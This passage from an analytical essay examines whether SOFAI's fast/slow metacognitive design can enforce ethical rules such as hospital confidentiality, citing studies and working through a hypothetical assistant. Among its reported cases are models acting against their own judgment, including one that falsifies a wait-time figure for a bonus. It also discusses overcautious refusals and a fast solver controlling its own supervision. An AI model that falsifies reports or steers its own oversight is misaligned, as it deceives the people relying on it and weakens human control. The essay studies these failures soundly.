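- To encourage metacognition, the machine also waits, but then asks whether the person wants to see the recommendation. The person has to judge whether they need help.

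A controller chooses among these nudges, or leaves the decision entirely to the person or the machine. It considers the machine's confidence and whether the machine or the person has done better on similar problems:

| Machine's confidence | Machine has done better | Person has done better |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nudge toward slow thinking | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Nudge toward fast thinking | Nudge toward metacognition |
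| High | Machine decides alone | Nudge toward slow thinking |

This allocation is for a setting that prioritizes good decisions, human learning and human agency. Other values would need a different table. The proposal has no formula for turning priorities into a table, so the designers have to make those ethical judgments themselves.

The table also conflicts with part of the text, which reserves nudges toward fast thinking for cases where the machine is highly confident and has the better record. In the table, the machine decides alone in those cases, and the person can only watch and learn from it. Giving the person no say is hard to reconcile with making human agency a priority, though the proposal lets designers rule out fully automatic decisions when the risks are too high.

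Nudging toward fast thinking raises an ethical problem, since it uses a known bias to make people agree with a machine. Ganapini and colleagues reply that people can still refuse the recommendation, but concede that such nudges can cause harm, especially to groups such as children. Their seven research questions include whether people actually feel free to refuse, whether AI recommendations have an anchoring effect, and whether people and machines decide better together than separately.

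The FASCAI proposal includes no experiment. It includes SOFAI only as one possible way to produce the machine's recommendation, with a plan to combine the two systems later. FASCAI's controller can involve a person, an option SOFAI's module lacks in the grid.

A later study from outside the group, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), reports an experiment on similar questions with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. They faced four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias, and received either no AI advice, advice if they clicked for it, advice by default or advice that encouraged reflection. AI could reduce bias, but how well it worked depended on its design and on the bias. It could also give people a plausible but unsound reason for a bad choice. If this holds more generally, a table based only on confidence and past performance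 leaves out an important factor, the kind of mistake the person is likely to make.

### What the 2025 papers say about values

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues suggest that an architecture like SOFAI's may offer a way to achieve value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act according to human values. Their example is the impulse to eat a large piece of cake. Metacognition can override it by drawing on System 2's insight that too much sugar is unhealthy.

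The example shows how a second process can stop a first one, but it concerns self-interest, which Knoks and Slavkovik treat as a separate domain from morality. The person also already wants to be healthy and only has to act on that desire. SOFAI has no such values unless its designers supply them, as they did with the grid's penalties.

According to the same article, the module decides "which values to prioritize" by setting its own parameters. The passage mentions two values, efficiency and accuracy. In the published algorithm, the module doesn't set its risk aversion, the parameter closest to an ethical priority. The introduction includes ethical judgment among the human abilities that AI still lacks, but the experiments test three others: skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control.

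*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* makes a more concrete proposal for further work. A language model would act as the fast solver, and other solvers, fast or slow, would supply information about values. The other solvers would contribute to the language model's answer instead of solving the whole problem separately.

The solvers could do so by providing explicit knowledge, such as a rule, for the system to add to the model's prompt. If a chatbot drafted a reply that revealed a customer's address, for example, a rule-based solver could identify the privacy rule it broke, and the model could try again. This would resemble SOFAI-LM's retry loop, with a rule about values in place of an error message. The solvers could also provide data for further training, including training on human feedback. This training would change the model before it received the user's question,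 so it would not involve the module's choice between solvers. The article reports no experiment with either method.

Rossi described a similar idea in an interview with Brodsky. Evaluators would compare a language model's answers with an organization's policies or ethical standards, and the system would prompt the model for a better answer if something seemed wrong. Each country or business unit could have its own evaluators, and if the rules changed, the evaluators would be updated instead of the model. The SOFAI experiments have used checkers for plans, graph colourings and computer programs, but none for an ethical standard. Rossi and Mattei's question about who decides the ethical limits would become a question about who writes the evaluators. Rossi answered in the interview that a separate metacognitive module lets users "co-create AI behavior", but this does not settle what should happen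 when those users disagree.

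## Whether the module's criteria carry over to ethical constraints

An evaluator like the one Rossi describes could flag an answer that broke a policy, but the module would still have to identify which answers need slower thought. The 2025 rule bases this decision on confidence, a record of past violations, expected reward, time and a risk setting. Its designers built these criteria for a grid in which they had defined the violations and set the point penalty for each.

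### Penalties as prices

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues deduct 4 points for each move on the grid and 50 for each constraint violation, so a violation counts the same as 12.5 moves. If the shortest route breaks one rule and the best permitted route is 12 moves longer, the detour loses 48 points, and a program that maximizes its total reward obeys the rule. If the permitted route is 13 moves longer, the detour loses 52 points, and the program breaks the rule.

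Risk aversion increases the penalty for violating a constraint, but the agent can still trade a violation for fewer moves. If the highest setting doubled the penalty (the paper doesn't give the factor), a violation would count as much as 25 moves. The slow solver can also lower this number because it gives the constraints less attention when a trip is unusually long, like a person who becomes more willing to break rules when running late.

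A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, can accept such trade-offs in principle but would object to the fixed penalty. Revealing that someone has a cold usually does less harm than revealing a psychiatric diagnosis, but the grid would deduct 50 points for either.

Many other moral views reject the trade itself. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent two similar violations by others, but a program that minimizes total penalties would commit the one violation to prevent the two. More moderate views allow someone to break a constraint when keeping it would be disastrous. On these views, small conveniences still cannot add up to a disaster, whereas in a sum of points, enough saved moves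 outweigh any finite penalty.

Everyday moral judgment seems closest to the moderate views. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes human morality as "rule-guided but not rule-bound", which fits what people said about cutting in line in the study by Awad and colleagues. People also tend to think that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason still owes an apology. On the grid, breaking a constraint deducts 50 points from the system's score and creates no further obligation.

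### Larger penalties and absolute rules

The easiest fix is a larger penalty. At 1,000 points, a violation would lose as many points as 250 moves. But the system sometimes slips into a cell it didn't choose, so a large penalty also makes it avoid remote risks. If a slip is equally likely to end in any of the seven other neighboring cells, a move next to one penalized cell has about a 1.4% chance of ending there. That risk lowers the expected score by 0.7 points if the penalty is 50 and by 14 points if it is 1,000, which is more than the system loses by making three moves. An assistant with a similarly large penalty might refuse harmless requests because each has a slight chance of leading to a breach.

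An absolute prohibition can't be traded off against other goals, but its author still has to define what it forbids. Banning every move that could end in a violation would stop the system almost everywhere, since nearly any move can land somewhere unintended. Banning only the choice of a forbidden move is workable, and it resembles the moral distinction between what people intend and what they risk. The system would still have to be allowed to give up in grids with no permitted route to the goal.

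Absolute rules can also conflict. An assistant told never to reveal a patient's record and never to withhold information that could save a life will eventually have to break one of these rules. Its designers could rank them, so that the higher rule always takes priority. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that some language models behave as if they follow such a ranking. When choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, DeepSeek's models always favored the younger one. People usually favored the younger patient too, but could prefer the older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A strict ranking is easy to program and predict, but philosophers usually object that it rules out compromise, so the slightest consideration at the top outweighs everything below.

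### Rejecting an answer outright

SOFAI's planning system comes closest to treating a requirement as a constraint, because it rejects any incomplete plan when the threshold is 1. An ethical version would need a program to check whether rules are met, and a hospital could write one for some rules. Such a program can test whether a reply contains anything from a patient's file and whether the file names the recipient as someone the patient has agreed to inform. It can't test whether the patient agreed freely or whether an emergency justifies an exception.

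The checker would also have to judge the reply as a whole. A share-based score, like the one for graph colouring, would give 0.9 to a reply with nine harmless statements and one that reveals a diagnosis.

Repeated attempts are riskier here than in graph colouring, where the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a model repeatedly generates answers that disclose something it shouldn't, and each has a 2% chance of getting past an imperfect checker. Over SOFAI-LM's 15 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%, if the attempts are independent. Feedback that identifies which words caused a rejection could raise that chance further. After one or two rejections, it would be safer for the system to refuse or ask a person.

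### Confidence and the record of past violations

When a checker can't decide whether an answer is right, the module has to rely on trust in the fast solver. Many ethical cases have no agreed right answer, so the most we can expect is that the solver's confidence is lower for contested cases.

Language models' answers often don't reflect this doubt. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum and the verdicts of people who replied. They asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. The models often repeated one verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. If the module measured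 confidence by asking a fast model several times, it would often find strong agreement on the cases that divide people most.

Training can make models express more doubt, but not necessarily in the cases where people are undecided. Dickerson and colleagues gave models the option of flipping a coin to choose between the two patients, and the models rarely took it. After further training on human decisions, they took it more often. But over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

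Language models tend to be overconfident even on questions that have right answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and that the gap widened as questions got harder.

The other part of trust, the record of past violations, is complete on the grid because every violation is detected immediately. But a breach of confidentiality may be discovered months later or never, and until it is, the decision that caused it counts in the fast solver's favor.

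A mismatch between what a model judges to be right and what it does could give the module another warning sign, and checking for it takes little compute. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave a model the same situation in two separate calls, once as the person who has to act and once as an observer. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can report the true average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. The language model OLMo-3 7B judged the honest figure to be right but entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios selected because they put it under pressure.

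SOFAI's module could ask a fast model both what is right and what it would do, then place less trust in the model if the answers conflict. This would help only with some models, since pressure measurably widened the gap between judgment and action in two of the five models tested across the full set of scenarios. The method would also miss every case in which a model's judgment and action are wrong in the same way.

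### A request for a patient's record

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a man messages a hospital's assistant, says he is a patient's brother and asks for her test results. She has not agreed to share them. The fast solver proposes sending them, with a confidence of 0.92. The assistant has answered 2,000 requests, 200 of them from relatives. It gave all 200 relatives what they asked for, and in 100 of those cases the patient had not agreed. Nobody logged these breaches as violations, so the fast solver's record is perfect.

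Trust is 0.92, the lower of 0.92 and 1. The conversation has gone as well as usual, and risk aversion (ra) is a moderate 0.6. Because trust is higher than risk aversion, the module sends the results without starting the slow solver, which might have looked for the patient's consent.

Logging the breaches would not change this outcome, because they make up 5% of all answers. The record would fall to 0.95 and trust would stay at 0.92. To change it, the module would have to keep a separate record for requests from relatives. That record would be 0.5, low enough to fail the quick check.

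At ra = 1, the maximum risk aversion, every answer fails the quick check. Suppose the slow solver needs 2 of the remaining 20 seconds, which makes its expected cost 0.1. The fast answer has an expected normalized reward of 0.9 because relatives like getting information. The slow solver sometimes refuses and has an expected reward of 0.7, so the expected gain from calling it is −0.2. With a reflection term of 0, the module still sends the results, because risk aversion amplifies recorded penalties and there are none in this case.

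Now suppose the hospital does log breaches, and each subtracts 1 from the reward at ra = 1. Half of the past disclosures to relatives were breaches, so the fast answer's expected reward falls to 0.4. The slow solver has no breaches on record and stays at 0.7. The gain is now 0.3, and the slow solver runs if there is enough time:

| Risk aversion | Breaches logged | Seconds left | Deciding values | Slow solver runs |
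|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 20 | Trust 0.92, above 0.6 | No |
| 0.6 | Yes | 20 | Trust 0.92, above 0.6 | No |
| 1 | No | 20 | Gain −0.2, cost 0.1 | No |
| 1 | Yes | 20 | Gain 0.3, cost 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 5 | Gain 0.3, cost 0.4 | No |
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | Cost 1.33, above 1 | No |

With 5 seconds left, the slow solver has time to finish, since it needs only 2, but the module discloses the results anyway. It is weighing the patient's privacy against waiting time, just as it weighs violations against moves in the grid. With 1.5 seconds left, the slow solver can't finish, so no setting can prevent the disclosure. If the assistant shortened its time limit whenever a caller claimed an emergency, anyone could bypass the slow solver by claiming one.

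A better default would be for the assistant to say that it can't share the results and will pass the message to the ward. Fabiano and colleagues gave the planning system a similar fallback. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over a decision helps most before a system has committed to an action. Disclosure is an extreme case because it can't be undone once the brother has read the results.

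Refusal isn't always safe either. If the patient is unconscious and an ambulance crew asks about her allergies, refusing to answer could kill her. Someone has to choose the default for each type of request in advance. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes handling urgent cases differently, with a fast model that imitates the decisions of a deliberative one. The quality of its answers would depend on how closely the emergency resembled the cases it had learned from.

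### Who sets the stakes

A risk aversion of 0.6 sounds cautious, but a result from research on escalation (handing a decision to a person) suggests otherwise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a program with accurate confidence should escalate when its probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The threshold is 0.75 if a wrong answer is 4 times as bad as asking, and 0.99 if it is 100 times as bad. SOFAI's quick check compares trust with ra in much the same way, so the formula is one way to interpret ra. With ra at 0.6, the hospital would be treating a breach of confidentiality as only 2.5 times as bad as running the slow solver for two seconds. Under an absolute prohibition, a wrong answer is infinitely worse than asking, so the threshold is 1.

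The formula treats the person's answer as correct, but a slow solver can also be wrong, and calling it doesn't help if it would make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a more general rule, which is to defer when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking.

The language model shouldn't choose the threshold for escalating by itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded when they escalated. Some models were equally likely to act or escalate when the accuracy was about 54%, while others still escalated most decisions when it was above 90%. Neither size nor architecture predicted the difference. The main tests covered tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Moral dilemmas appear only in an appendix, because the researchers don't consider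 them a typical task for an AI agent.

People would therefore have to set the stakes, and a single number would not be enough. In the grid experiment, ra stayed the same for a whole set of trips, but a hospital assistant receives trivial and serious requests in the same minute. Telling them apart is already a large part of moral judgment. If the fast solver does this, it controls its own supervision. A fixed list of sensitive topics avoids this problem but misses unusual cases. For example, "When does my sister's appointment end?" sounds harmless, but it is a sensitive question if the appointment is at a cancer clinic.

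### What the slow solver would add

The expected gain depends on whether deliberation improves moral decisions. Some evidence suggests it rarely changes the verdict. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models with their thinking modes on and off (or as low as possible). The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. The scenarios have no answer key, so the changes could be improvements or mistakes. But thinking made three of the models more consistent across versions of a scenario that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion.

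Deliberation seems to do little to protect moral judgments from irrelevant influences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts models gave when asked in three different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict all three times in 69% of cases with extended thinking, compared with 68% for the standard model. Deliberation can also make a model more susceptible. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o followed nudges that appealed to moral authority 10% of the time at baseline, 32% when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56% when it could reason at any length.

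Deliberation can change a model's actions much more than its verdicts. When Reblitz-Richardson asked Llama 3.1 8B to think about what was at stake before acting, the average probability of the rule-breaking option was 35 percentage points lower than in a control where the model restated the situation. This supports calling a slow solver before an assistant acts, even if deliberation would hardly change its verdict.

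Deliberation moved the models toward the stated rule, even when the rule protected nobody. Reblitz-Richardson built 264 scenarios in which someone absent would suffer an imminent loss if the model waited for a required approval. The model could follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would not help in time. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 140 of the 258 scenarios with usable answers when it answered without reasoning, and in 65 when it reasoned first.

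These results matter for reflection, which on the grid compares trips by points that neither solver assigns. Ethical cases seldom come with such a score. The obvious substitute is to treat the slow solver's answer as correct and count every disagreement as the fast solver's mistake. If GPT-OSS-20B filled both roles, reflection would count 86 of those 140 protective answers as mistakes, because the model abandoned them after reasoning. The module would then call the slow solver more often and protect fewer people.

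Someone who thinks approval rules should have no exceptions would welcome that result. Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of the scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine. In either case, the slow solver's moral standard would become the system's, and no part of SOFAI is designed to check it.

### Learning from experience

Yan and colleagues describe SOFAI's learning as "distilling deliberative reasoning into reactive policies". Aristotle offers a precedent in moral philosophy, since he thought that people become honest or brave by practicing until good conduct is a habit. For routine matters, such as confirming a caller's identity, a fast habit is probably better than deliberating every time.

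The danger is that two cases can look alike but differ in one important fact. Suppose the system describes each request with ten facts, and a new request differs from an old one only in that the patient has not consented. The two descriptions share 9 of 11 distinct facts, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.82. Plan-SOFAI's retrieval solver would return the old answer, which was to disclose, with a confidence of 0.82.

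Small details often change moral judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made minimal changes to moral dilemmas, such as turning a stranger into a family member. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the option that broke a moral rule. The judgments of the 132 people they surveyed also shifted, most strongly in response to family ties. In the hospital case, a signed consent should justify opening the file, but the man being her brother should not. A system that stores only requests and answers cannot determine which of these details matters. It would be safer to store the deciding fact with each answer and reuse the answer only when that fact holds again.

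Unlogged breaches cause trouble here too. They enter the record as successes, and the fast solver repeats them.

### The case for carrying the design over

SOFAI's separation of solving from checking suits the many ethical constraints that organizations already write down, such as consent requirements, spending limits and conflict-of-interest rules. A program outside the language model can apply such a rule however confident or persuasive the model's answer is. There is also some evidence that the stakes setting helps, since raising it roughly halved violations on the grid without retraining either solver. A hospital could use a higher setting for psychiatric records than for parking questions.

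The module's log would also help with audits. In the patient example, it would show a confidence of 0.92, a threshold of 0.6 and no violations in 2,000 answers. An auditor might well find the lack of violations suspicious and check a sample of the answers. A model's own explanation is a weaker basis for an audit. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justify their choices with more sophisticated moral principles than the choices reflect.

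Calculating risk explicitly can work well when the inputs are accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected loss from acting before deciding whether to escalate. When given an accuracy figure, the model made the right decision in all but one borderline case, including on a type of task not included in its training. Without the figure, it made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84%.

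SOFAI reasonably weighs the expected gain from deliberation against the time and computation it takes, but ethical cases rarely provide the numbers needed for this comparison. The design transfers best where a rule is explicit and a program can look up the relevant facts. For example, an assistant could check for consent, refuse if it is missing, and send unusual requests to a person. It would need SOFAI's checker and log, but hardly any of its estimates of confidence and reward.

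### A test of transfer

Researchers could test the full rule on pairs of fictional hospital requests that differ in one fact. In 450 pairs, that fact would be whether the patient had consented, and in another 450, whether a written exception applied, such as an emergency. A panel of patients and clinicians would vote on a further 100 contested pairs, and the researchers would keep the split of votes, not just the majority. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) provides 100 dilemmas with separate System 1 and System 2 votes from people, which researchers could use to check whether the module deliberates in cases where people change their minds.

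Every version of the system would use the same fast and slow models. The test would compare the 2025 rule with each model alone, random calls to the slow model at the same rate, a fixed rule that calls the slow model for any request involving a patient's file, and a checker that rejects disclosures made without consent. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a breach rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 435 requests per version, so 450 pairs would be enough.

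The researchers could then hide none, half or 90% of past breaches from the module's log, shorten the time limit, and try several values of ra between 0 and 1. They could also swap a slow solver that applies rules strictly for one that allows exceptions, and see whether reflection makes the whole system behave more like whichever solver they installed. To test learning, they would present the second request of a pair after the system had stored its answer to the first.

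The researchers would need to count breaches and wrongful refusals separately, since an assistant that refuses everything never breaches confidentiality. For contested requests, they could compare how often the module deliberates with how much the panel disagreed. They could score the slow solver's reasoning with criteria like those in *MoReBench* (2025), which include whether a response explains how it weighs the moral considerations against one another.

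The criteria would carry over if the 2025 rule led to fewer breaches than calling the slow solver at random at the same rate, with no more wrongful refusals, and kept that advantage when half the breaches were missing from the log. The 2025 rule would probably fail the last condition, because missing breaches make the fast solver's record and expected reward look better. The fixed rule uses neither, so missing breaches would not change when it calls the slow solver.
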